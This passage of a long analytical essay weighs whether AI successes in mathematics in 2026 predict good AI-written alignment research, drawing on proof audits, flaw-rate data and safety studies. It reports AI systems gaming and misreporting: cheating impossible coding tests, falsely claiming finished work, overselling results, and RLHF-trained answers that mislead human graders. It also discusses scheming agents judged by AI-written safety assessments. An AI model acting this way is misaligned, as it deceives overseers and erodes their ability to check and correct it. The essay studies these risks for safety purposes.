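The lucky period Snider describes depends on AI being narrow, but the narrower AI is, the less reason there is to expect its success in mathematics to carry over to alignment research. Patel agrees that AI is still narrow, remarking that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do a video editor's job. Snider can answer that interpretability is more like mathematics than video editing is, which seems right, but this applies to much less of conceptual alignment research.

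### Whether there is a solution to find

A commenter called Random Developer replied that Snider's conclusion depends on whether there is anything for automated safety research to find. If alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, the proof is excellent news. Random Developer suspects that alignment robust enough to hold against a superintelligence is far harder or impossible. In that case, an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is already good enough to help build more capable AI, but may be nowhere near good enough to make lasting progress on alignment.

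Random Developer admits to having an intuition here but no real argument. Specialists are divided too. In an August 2026 debate, transcribed by gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was roughly beyond the reach of current human institutions. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Resolution, signalled strong disagreement. The good behaviour of current models doesn't settle the disagreement. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) rates most current language models as pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

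Snider's case for seeing the proof as good news doesn't depend on a complete solution to alignment. The August result was a large advance though it fell well short of proving the Riemann hypothesis. Better interpretability tools could likewise help people catch a dangerous model even if nobody ever solves alignment in general. But mathematicians knew exactly how far short the August result fell, while an alignment researcher with a partial solution may not know which part is missing.

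Random Developer imagines a superhuman alignment researcher that tells its developers that alignment, in the sense they need, doesn't exist. They tell it to try harder and make no mistakes, and it does its best. In August, Claude doubted that it could make progress, and similar encouragement worked because there was a result to find and people could check it. If there is no result to find and nobody can check the work, developers who give the same encouragement are in effect asking for slop.

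## The view that success in mathematics says little about alignment research

The third view is that the same AI systems will produce breakthroughs in other fields and slop in alignment. Wentworth gave this view in reply to the commenter who suggested testing AI systems on long-standing puzzles. If Wentworth is right, people should have expected something like the Riemann proof whether or not AI-written alignment research would be any good.

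Wentworth gave three reasons to doubt that AI's ability in mathematics carries over to alignment research. First, problems whose answers are hard to verify are a different class from those whose answers are easy to verify, so ability at one could easily fail to transfer to the other. Second, where verification is hard, training rewards answers that suit the evaluators' biases. Third, AI output already gets worse as checking gets harder. Writing in early 2025, Wentworth also thought that strong AI probably still required one more advance as large as the transformer. If so, today's systems would be a poor guide to it.

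### Problems that nobody can safely test

A note from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, explains the difference in terms of feedback. The most informative way to test something is usually to use it and see what happens, but this can do harm. Researchers learn more from giving a drug to patients than from testing it in a petri dish, but the patients may die. Developers who want an AI system to make money can approach the risky test in small steps, rewarding the system for gains in a simulated trading account, then in a real one, then for raising the value of a company. Even at the last step, a reckless company might survive several failures. Alignment may have no such steps between its safe proxies and the direct test, which nobody can run safely.

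This makes a failure of transfer unsurprising, but it doesn't show that one will happen. Carlsmith also points out that other sciences have evaluation problems. Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve them, since a cure for cancer is worth a great deal. Empirical alignment research is hard to evaluate in much the same ways as biology, so Carlsmith expects that by the time AI systems can do good biology, there will be reason for optimism about empirical alignment research too. There is less reason for optimism about conceptual work, which Carlsmith compares to philosophy and futurism, where people disagree persistently and have a weak record of telling good work from bad.

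Experiments don't settle everything in ordinary science either. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay describes looking up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical messenger and finding two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. The commenter thinks the shorter figure measures how long the messenger takes to drift out of the gap between cells. Repeating both experiments would only produce the same two numbers. Carlsmith answered that researchers can probably test this explanation once someone has proposed it, but the commenter was more worried that nobody would propose it. Similarly, a person can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper has missed an important idea, but has nothing specific to check if the reviewer says that nothing is missing.

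### What training rewards

Suppose an alignment team has a new training method and a simple mathematical model of an agent. The team hopes to prove that, in this mathematical model, the method always produces an agent that lets people switch it off. In fact it doesn't. The team puts the question to an AI system, which might give either of two answers:

- **A sound but unwelcome answer:** half a page of untidy algebra that describes a case in which the agent resists. It is correct, and it ends the project.
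- **A flawed but appealing answer:** an elegant proof that the method works, in which one step assumes that the agent doesn't mind being switched off.

The system writes each answer in both Lean and prose. A proof checker scores the Lean versions, giving the sound answer 1 and the flawed one 0. A human grader scores the prose versions. The grader is honest and sometimes spots the bad step in the flawed answer, but usually finds its proof clear, insightful and in line with what the team already believes. On average, the grader gives the flawed answer 0.8 and the sound one 0.5.

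Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a standard idealized version of this. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With only two possible answers, this gives:

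odds of the flawed answer after training = odds before × e^(β × (score of flawed − score of sound))

If the system gives the flawed answer 20% of the time before training, the odds start at 0.25. The table shows the share of flawed answers after training.

| Training pressure β | Scored by the proof checker | Scored by the human grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | about 3% | about 31% |
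| 5 | about 0.2% | about 53% |
| 10 | about 0.001% | about 83% |

The same system becomes almost perfectly reliable under the checker and mostly wrong under the grader, though it doesn't intend to deceive in either case. Because more training improves its answers under the checker but worsens them under the grader, Wentworth can accept every AI advance in mathematics and still expect alignment research to get worse.

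Ability helps somewhat. If the system starts with 1% flawed answers instead of 20%, it reaches about 2% at β = 2 and 17% at β = 10. Shapira and colleagues likewise find that training has little to amplify when a model is already confident of the right answer. They study one bias, agreement with a user's false belief, and derive a penalty that stops training from increasing it. The penalty is useful for a bias developers have identified, but doesn't help with one they share and haven't noticed.

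*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found the same effect in practice, though with models that are now old. The models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model toward answers that people rate highly. Approval rose, but correctness didn't necessarily rise with it. The error rate of the people judging the answers also rose, from 42.9% to 58.5% on a question-answering task and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. Models trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less often, which suggests that the faulty reward caused the problem.

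Developers can replace the human grader with a rubric, a list of criteria that another AI model checks. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models this way and had three leading models from different developers judge the results. A stronger checker gave models credit for far fewer criteria they hadn't met, though it still made some of these errors. But a stronger checker didn't solve the problem when the rubric left out important ways an answer could be bad. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. Because the judges were also AI models, they may have had their own biases.

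In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth doubts that asking the AI to criticize its own proposal would work, because arguments that sound good to a particular group of researchers are much easier to find than a solution. The team that liked the elegant proof would also be judging the criticism.

### Harder to check, or just harder

More recent evidence partly supports Wentworth's claim that quality already falls as checking gets harder. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues add that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples.

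These examples don't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of lacking a check. The coding tasks were extremely hard, but it was easy to check whether the code worked. A comparison would support Wentworth only if the tasks were equally hard but differed in how easily they could be checked. The Riemann proof comes close, since Alpöge had a Lean version that the kernel accepted and a prose version that he called slop. But that is only one case, and he was complaining that nobody could read the prose, which doesn't mean it was wrong.

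In *Alignment is not solved*, an otherwise optimistic essay from January 2026, Anthropic's Jan Leike reports that the company spent much of 2025 looking for ways to supervise hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He didn't know why, but his best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic had reliable answers didn't benefit from reasoning, so its methods had nothing to improve. If so, the poor results may reflect those particular tasks more than fuzzy tasks in general.

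### Fuzzy tasks that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues give the most detailed version of the argument. They imagine a company that uses each generation of AI agents to research the safety of the next, and assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming either. The company uses this estimate to decide whether to deploy that agent.

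Fuzzy tasks, unlike crisp ones such as proving a theorem, have no clear criteria for success, so reasonable experts may disagree. Some are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognize a picture of a bus, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes it one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement on it is systematically flawed. Asking more people doesn't remove the error, because they tend to make the same mistake.

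This distinction weakens Amodei's case for transfer. Models that trained largely on checkable tasks have also become good at some fuzzy ones, such as writing, which looks like evidence that ability carries over. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are reliable judges of writing, so developers could train models on human ratings of it directly. That success therefore says little about tasks on which the ratings themselves mislead. (They also propose experiments on transfer, some using finished research projects whose results are already known.)

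AI systems can take the crisp parts of alignment research and leave the fuzzy parts to people only if the two can be separated. Leike thinks researchers can make much of the field measurable, and that decisions requiring research taste take up very little of his team's time. A commenter on the essay objects that fuzzy judgement runs through all the work. A model that writes the code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns are interesting enough to report. It isn't practical for people to check every such decision, and they can't check only the important ones without knowing which those are.

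### Why reviewers may miss an AI system's mistakes

Human researchers also make mistakes that reviewers miss, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI systems will make more of them, chiefly because developers train the systems to win human approval. This could happen even if reviewers never prefer a flawed answer, as a small example shows.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI-written papers contain a serious error, and reviewers can spot 80 of these errors but not the other 20. The developers train the system on the reviewers' verdicts, and it learns to avoid nine in ten of the errors they can spot and none of the others. Of the next 1,000 papers, 28 have a serious error, and reviewers catch 8 of them. The share of papers with a serious error has fallen from 10% to 2.8%, but the share of these errors that reviewers catch has fallen from 80% to about 29%, and 20 errors still go undetected. An outsider who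 sees only that reviewers now catch 8 errors instead of 80 would think the system had become ten times as reliable.

AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model taking the test tell what it is for. A reviewer who has seen this mistake once can look for it next time. But models can sometimes recognize who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so they might also recognize a test from clues that no reviewer would think to check.

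A solution to alignment might also depend on concepts that people can't follow. With no formal proof checker to verify the argument, reviewers would have to accept it on trust or reject it.

The volume of AI-written work pressures reviewers to hurry and makes hidden connections between papers harder to notice. A commenter on a summary of the paper doubts that this will lead to overconfidence, because people will know that AI-written research contains slop and will discount all of it. Millions of AI-written papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. That would waste most of the work, but nobody would deploy a dangerous system because of it. The objection seems right if people discount by about the right amount. But if they estimate how much slop there is from the errors they catch, as in the example above, they will discount too little.

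### Models that make the same mistakes

Research groups that make different mistakes can correct each other. This works less well if the researchers are copies of one AI system, or of a few similar ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. For each pair of models, the correlation between their errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, with an average of 0.77. (A correlation of 0 would mean the errors were unrelated, and 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly.) The study gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

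If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Adding more models of the same kind achieves very little. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and ten models to about 1.3. At a correlation of 0.2, ten people are equivalent to about 3.6.

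The comparison with people is rough because the human range comes from earlier research. Forecasters also share some error whenever an event surprises everyone. Alignment researchers may well be more alike than members of a forecasting crowd, because they read the same papers and often work at the same companies.

More capable models may make more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable, even after accounting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying design. The models in these studies are old, and the trend may not have continued. If it has, using one AI system to review another's alignment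 research will catch fewer errors than their separate records suggest.

### Ten sound papers and one shared assumption

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a set of AI-written papers (ten here, though their paper gives no number), each with evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, roughly the theory that training picks out one of the many characters a model can play, and that the model's behaviour follows from that character.

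Suppose the company starts with a 20% probability that the next agent is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4. Each paper reports a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, each one halves the odds. Ten papers divide the odds by 1,024, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.02%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the persona selection model is wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming agent would produce the reassuring results just as often as an honest one. The papers then multiply the odds by:

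0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

The odds of scheming fall from 0.25 to about 0.025, which is a probability of about 2.5%. That probability is about a hundred times what the company would get by treating the papers as independent.

| Reassuring papers | Probability of scheming if the papers are independent | Probability of scheming with the shared assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
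| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

After about ten papers, more of the same kind do almost nothing to reduce the risk. The remaining risk comes from the assumption they share, and only research that tests that assumption can reduce it. Reviewers who check the papers one at a time won't find the problem, because each paper is correct given the assumption.

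Anyone who knows about the shared assumption can do this calculation, but the papers may share one that nobody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them do. The company could ask an agent to choose a few key papers and judge only those, but it would then rely on the agent's judgement of which papers matter. Combining results is much safer in mathematics, because if ten theorems depend on an unproved conjecture, a formal proof that uses them has to state the conjecture as an assumption.

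### Can someone cite both the failures and the successes?

Demski's and Wentworth's arguments both imply that people will accept alignment research with serious errors, but they differ on whether a better record in mathematics should reassure anyone. If fake proofs are the evidence for a general disposition to prefer convincing answers, as Demski argues, people should worry less as fake proofs become rarer. Wentworth's argument gives them no such reason to worry less, even if an AI system never made another mistake in mathematics.

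This position has a cost. Let G mean that an AI system does good alignment research, and M that it does well in mathematics. The probabilities have to satisfy:

P(G) = P(M) × P(G given M) + P(not M) × P(G given not M)

If success in mathematics doesn't change the probability of G, failure can't change it either. Someone who dismisses the Riemann proof as irrelevant to alignment research can't then treat a batch of fake proofs as a warning about it.

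Someone who makes the weaker claim, that success is only weak evidence, can still consistently be alarmed by failure if they expected success. Suppose they give G a 30% chance and are 90% sure that the system will do well in mathematics. If success raises the chance of G only to 32%, failure has to lower it to 12%. If they had thought success and failure equally likely, failure would lower it only to 28%. So people who were surprised by how well AI systems did in mathematics in 2026 can't use this defence.

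A better defence depends on how the proof is checked. A fake proof in prose is evidence of how a system behaves when its work only has to satisfy a reader, as in most conceptual alignment research, whereas a machine-checked proof is evidence of how it behaves when its work has to pass a proof checker. So someone can consistently worry about the fake proofs in *BrokenMath* without being reassured by the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But they must then also count it as good news when models write correct proofs in prose or admit that they are stuck.

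Bowkis and colleagues need a distinction like this because they class proving a theorem as a crisp task but also list "compelling but false mathematical proofs" among the errors of current models. The false proofs show that models can produce convincing errors, but they are weak evidence about how often this happens on fuzzy tasks. The paper's main arguments, about human feedback and shared assumptions, would be just as strong without them.

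Wentworth's claim that quality falls as checking gets harder depends on AI systems doing well in mathematics, since it rests on the contrast between good work there and slop elsewhere. If they failed at machine-checkable proofs as often as at alignment research, people would have more reason to distrust them in general, but it would be less likely that their alignment research is poor because it is hard to check.

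## How often AI proofs are wrong, and who finds the errors

During 2026, mathematicians and AI companies graded enough AI proofs to roughly estimate the flaw rate and, less often, the detection rate. The results range from no errors in 465 proofs to major errors in ten out of ten. Much of that spread comes from how hard the problems were and how capable the systems were, and much of the rest from whether someone had thrown out the bad proofs before the count.

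### February: ten lemmas and 700 Erdős problems

First Proof is a project that tests AI systems on problems mathematicians have solved but not yet published, so a model can't look up the answer. For the first round, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas (minor theorems used to prove a larger result) from their own research. In their own tests, language models produced a confident proof of every lemma, but only two of the ten proofs were correct (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). A nearly identical proof of one of those two lemmas turned out to exist already.

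AI companies also entered systems they hadn't released. OpenAI posted ten proofs, and its chief scientist thought that six had a high chance of being correct. By Liu's account, expert reviewers eventually accepted about five. A majority of assessors accepted six proofs from Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built. These counts are less reliable than they look because First Proof's organizers didn't grade the round or check how much help the systems had. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* also acknowledges that for some problems people picked the best of a few attempts.

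OpenAI's prediction gives a rough estimate of how often its reviewers caught wrong proofs. If all five correct proofs were among the six the company believed were correct, its reviewers doubted four of the five wrong ones and missed one. Outside mathematicians pointed out possible gaps in at least one of the six on the day OpenAI posted them.

Google DeepMind also ran Aletheia on 700 problems from a database of questions that Paul Erdős posed. Aletheia checks and revises its own proofs, and DeepMind's mathematicians graded 200 of the answers that passed this check. They found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős intended. For the other 50, Aletheia had interpreted the question in a way that missed its point and often made it trivial. A checker who looked only for invalid steps would have passed all 63. The flaw rate is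 68.5%, or 93.5% if a correct answer to the wrong question counts as an error. Liu credits Aletheia with solving four open problems on its own.

### June: thirty referees

First Proof's second round was much better controlled. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four systems on ten new problems. They ran the systems themselves, so nobody could help the systems, and about 30 experts graded the anonymized proofs, with two or three referees for each proof. One system produced nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, which left 39 submissions.

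The referees counted a flaw as minor if they were confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it and that the fix wouldn't need checking. On this basis the editors passed 17 submissions, asked for major revisions to 3 and rejected 19, so 56% did not pass.

At least four of the 22 failed submissions were presented as incomplete, so they weren't false claims. Excluding those four, 18 of 35 submissions failed, or 51%. One system, Momus, also had technical trouble during its run, and only one of its submissions passed. The other three systems failed on 13 of their 29 submissions.

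The referees often saw proofs that covered routine steps in great detail but treated the hardest step only briefly. On a geometry problem by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited essentially the statement it had to prove as a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers. The paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed. The model also cited a real result about random processes but claimed that it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows a negligible set of exceptions. The editors thought a non-expert would have had trouble finding this second error.

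ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed on five problems, and the editors' summaries don't mention it admitting failure on any of them. So c in the earlier formula, the share of a model's failures that it presents as successes, seems to have been close to 1 here. But the prompt, which came from OpenAI, told the model not to return until it had a complete proof. That left it little room to say it was stuck, so the same model might report failure more often with a different prompt.

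Expert referees seem to catch most flawed proofs of this kind. In at least twelve of the 19 rejections, every referee who gave a verdict recommended rejecting the proof. Each theorem had already been proved, so the referees could compare the two arguments, which referees of a new result can't do. Checking could still be slow. One proof relied on a claim that it wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees spent a long time on this claim and concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

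### August: ten results with Lean proofs

On 1 August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. An internal model produced the arguments, people wrote the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized the main results in Lean.

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 reviewers' assessments, one to three for each chapter of OpenAI's manuscript. It audited the reviews and didn't reconstruct all ten proofs. It found no confirmed serious error in a main result that had survived scrutiny.

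One alleged error turned out not to be in the manuscript. An early audit of the chapter on quantum information objected that a formula used the probability of success where it needed the probability of failure. In the typeset manuscript, a bar over one symbol marks it as failure, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection was reasonable given the extracted text, but it didn't apply to the formula OpenAI had written. This case shows how checkers might reject a sound proof, which the earlier arithmetic assumed never happens.

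The reviewers were least satisfied with chapter 8, on a volume conjecture in geometry. Neither of its two reviewers confirmed an error, but one wanted major revisions because the argument skipped too much for anyone to verify fully from the text. Sienicki and Sienicki class this as incomplete verification, which seems right, because a reviewer who can't follow a step has neither checked it nor found a mistake in it.

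Later work gives some results further support. For example, another mathematician proved a stronger version of the chapter 7 result on how hard certain lattice problems are to approximate. If the definitions match, the stronger theorem implies OpenAI's, which then no longer depends on OpenAI's proof alone.

The ten main results have no known errors, which is impressive, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how often the model's proofs are flawed. The company had Lean proofs of all ten before it announced them. If the model had also produced a hundred false proofs that it couldn't formalize, the announcement could have been the same.

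### October: 722 manuscripts and a third round

OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and, on 6 October, released 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired fourteen others. They consider repairs on this scale normal for frontier mathematics.

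Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would have rejected the step with the wrong sign, so the affected results were presumably among those without a complete formal proof. It is harder to tell whether the fourteen repairs also involved such results, because a manuscript can contain mistakes in its prose even if its main theorem has a formal proof.

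Withdrawn and repaired manuscripts together make up 2.4% of the release. This figure isn't comparable to the 56% of submissions that failed in June, because First Proof's referees graded everything the systems submitted, while OpenAI chose what to release. Four days is also too short for specialists to read 722 manuscripts.

First Proof published its third round on 14 October. Five systems each had 24 hours to work on ten new problems, and reviewers again graded the results without knowing which system had produced them. First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores for wrong answers, to give systems a reason to submit nothing when stuck. The table gives the June and October results. The October counts come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), and the information about the underlying models comes from First Proof's *Third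 Batch* (2026).

| Round | System | Main underlying model | Passed or correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 |
| June | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 |
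| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 of 10 |
| October | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10 (declined 5) |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 |

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Differences within a round are easier to interpret. In October, three systems that relied mainly on the same model had scores ranging from 4 to 9. ProofCouncil, which also calls several other models, cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone. Even one model therefore has no single flaw rate, because the rate also depends on the software around it and on how much computing power people pay for.

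The share of submitted proofs that are wrong depends both on how many problems a model can solve and on how often it admits that it can't solve one. Siege, which Anthropic provided, solved three problems, declined five and submitted wrong proofs for two. It declined most of the problems it couldn't solve, but 40% of the proofs it submitted were still wrong. The figure was at most 30% for GPT-6 Astra, which solved more than twice as many problems. Both percentages are imprecise because there were so few problems.

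### How the flaw rate depends on the problem

First Proof's problems are meant to be hard. For the June round, the organizers first tested candidate problems on several models, and the ten problems they chose were ones that none of those models had solved. Flaw rates on problems chosen this way will be higher than on the lemmas that mathematicians typically prove in their daily work.

On easy mathematics, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* using only Euclid's definitions, his axioms and earlier propositions. Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 to 10 proofs wrong in each of three runs, or 1.5% to 2.2%. It proved every proposition correctly at least once, so most of the errors look like occasional slips. The errors were mostly on harder propositions. The human proofs of the propositions it got wrong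 average 755 words, compared with 153 words for those where it cited exactly the same results as the human proof.

An AI judge found no errors in single runs by the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Even if the judge caught every error, a result of 0 in 465 is compatible with a true flaw rate of up to about 0.6%. Human experts checked the errors the judge reported for Opus 4.6 and a sample of that model's more unusual proofs, but they did not check most of the proofs the judge passed. The rates could therefore be somewhat higher for all three models. These theorems are also among the best known in mathematics, and the models have probably seen many proofs of them.

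Flaw rates ranged from about 2% on Euclid to about half on the June problems. This fits the earlier point that a problem's difficulty can greatly change the flaw rate without any change in the model's honesty. Even the June problems may be too easy to show how AI would do on the hardest alignment questions, since each had a known answer with a short proof.

### An AI system that looks for errors

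First Proof needed about 30 experts to grade ten problems, and nobody can organize that for every AI proof. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built OSVerify, an agent described in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, to reject bad proofs before an expert has to read them. They split the work into finding possible errors and checking them, on the theory that it is easier to confirm a suspected error than to find one. The proposer divides a proof into smaller and smaller parts and looks for possible errors in each, raising many false alarms. The validator then considers one suspected error at a time, with the whole proof in view, and decides whether it is a false alarm, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It judges each suspected error 16 times, and OSVerify rejects the proof if enough of the verdicts on any one error are "serious".

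Nie and colleagues measured each method's detection rate, which is the share of flawed proofs it rejected when allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid ones. They used an old, weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems too hard for the checker to solve reliably. Putnam100 contains solutions to competition problems, Hard2Verify contains difficult model-written solutions that experts have marked step by step, and FirstProof-Eval contains solutions to First Proof problems.

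| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One verdict on the whole proof | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means a single verdict rejected too many valid proofs, so the only way to stay within the limit was to accept every proof. Nie and colleagues chose the cut-offs for voting and OSVerify using the same proofs they tested them on, so both methods would probably do somewhat worse on new proofs.

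On research problems, even the best version missed more than a third of the flawed proofs. How much this matters depends on how many of the proofs are valid to begin with. If p is the share that are valid, d the detection rate and r the share of valid proofs that the checker wrongly rejects, Nie and colleagues' formula for the number of proofs an expert has to read for each valid one is:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − d) / (p(1 − r))

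With d = 0.623 and r = 0.05, at the bottom right of the table, the expert reads about 1.4 proofs for each valid one if half the proofs are valid, and about 28% of the proofs that pass are wrong. If only 2% are valid, the expert reads about 20 for each valid one, and about 95% of those that pass are wrong. Without the checker, the expert would have to read 50, so the checker saves a lot of work when valid proofs are rare, but passing it isn't enough reason to rely on a proof.

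Stronger models do better, and Nie and colleagues used them when they applied OSVerify to real papers. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, which came from the October release, according to Liu's notes. OpenAI's internal models had missed the mistakes, but human experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions still held after revision.

OSVerify also found the error mentioned earlier that 12 rounds of AI review had missed in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 50 years. If each round had an independent 22% chance of catching the error, all 12 would have missed it only about 5% of the time. Either the reviewers were very unlikely to catch this error, or they tended to miss the same things, so extra rounds added little.

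In another case that Liu describes, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture in representation theory and another AI system, Codex, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found a second error that invalidated the proof.

People who worked on OSVerify chose all these examples, so the examples don't show how often ordinary AI review misses serious errors. Other AI judges tend to be too generous. *QEDBench* (2026) compares their marks for university-level proofs with those of human experts, and Llama 4 Maverick's marks were higher than the experts' by up to 0.36 on average. On the same scale, the experts gave the strongest model's proofs 0.91.

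A judge can also approve a valid proof of the wrong theorem, as a careless reader might have done with 50 of Aletheia's answers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests error-finding on solutions from First Proof's June round. Its method includes a separate step to check whether a proof addresses the assigned problem.

### Errors found and errors present

The number of known errors can be far lower than the number of actual errors. Four days after the October release, OpenAI had corrected or withdrawn 17 of 722 manuscripts (2.4%). OSVerify examined eleven preprints closely and found mistakes in all of them. If these had been a random sample of the release, more than three quarters of the manuscripts would probably have contained a nontrivial mistake. They weren't random, since each claimed to solve a central problem in its field, and long, ambitious papers may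 contain more mistakes than short ones. But much of the gap between 2.4% and 100% must come from how closely people had checked the papers.

If a serious error is one that overturns the main result, most of those mistakes don't count toward the flaw rate. If it is one whose correction someone else would have to check, more of them may count, but the published descriptions don't establish how many. This makes flaw rates from different sources hard to compare. The 56% figure from June uses the stricter definition, while the three withdrawals in October involve arguments that failed.

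Known errors give only a lower limit on the share of proofs that are wrong, unless someone has measured what share of errors the checkers catch by giving them proofs whose errors are already known. OSVerify's benchmark does this for one checker, but nobody has done it for the combination of specialists, OpenAI staff and AI reviewers who read the October manuscripts. The three withdrawals therefore show that at least 0.4% of the manuscripts were seriously wrong, and the true share could be much higher, especially among results without Lean proofs.

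### What companies leave out

Companies filter their AI's proofs before publishing them. OpenAI published results on about 9% of the problems it tried in October. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs came with OpenAI's prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Outsiders can't tell from the other proofs how many false ones OpenAI discarded.

Suppose two companies each try 4,000 problems and get 360 correct proofs. Company A's model also produces 1,200 false proofs, and its filter catches 99% of them. Company B's model produces 40 false proofs, and its filter catches 70% of them. These numbers are invented, but they were chosen so that each company publishes the same total number of results as OpenAI's release.

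| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct proofs | 360 | 360 |
| False proofs | 1,200 | 40 |
| Flaw rate f | 77% | 10% |
| Detection rate d | 99% | 70% |
| Published, and wrong | 372, of which 12 | 372, of which 12 |
| If the filter caught only 40% | 1,080, of which 720 | 384, of which 24 |

The two companies publish equally reliable mathematics. If each company used its model for work in which a filter catches only 40% of errors, two thirds of Company A's published results would be wrong, compared with about 6% of Company B's. Conceptual alignment research may well be work of this kind. A good published record in mathematics would not reveal this difference, because it shows only how well the model and the filter do together.

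First Proof's later rounds avoid this problem because the organizers ran the systems themselves and published every answer. These rounds cover only twenty problems, but they are a better guide to a model's unfiltered work than the August and October releases.

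## What a machine-checked proof does and does not guarantee

A strict enough filter can get reliable mathematics out of a very unreliable model. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) had a small model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, try each of 659 competition problems 128 times. These roughly 84,000 attempts produced valid Lean proofs for 25 problems. Because Lean checked the proofs, nobody has to trust the model to believe them. If most AI mathematics owes its reliability to Lean in this way, we can learn little from AI's record in mathematics about fields that have nothing like Lean.

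### What the kernel checks

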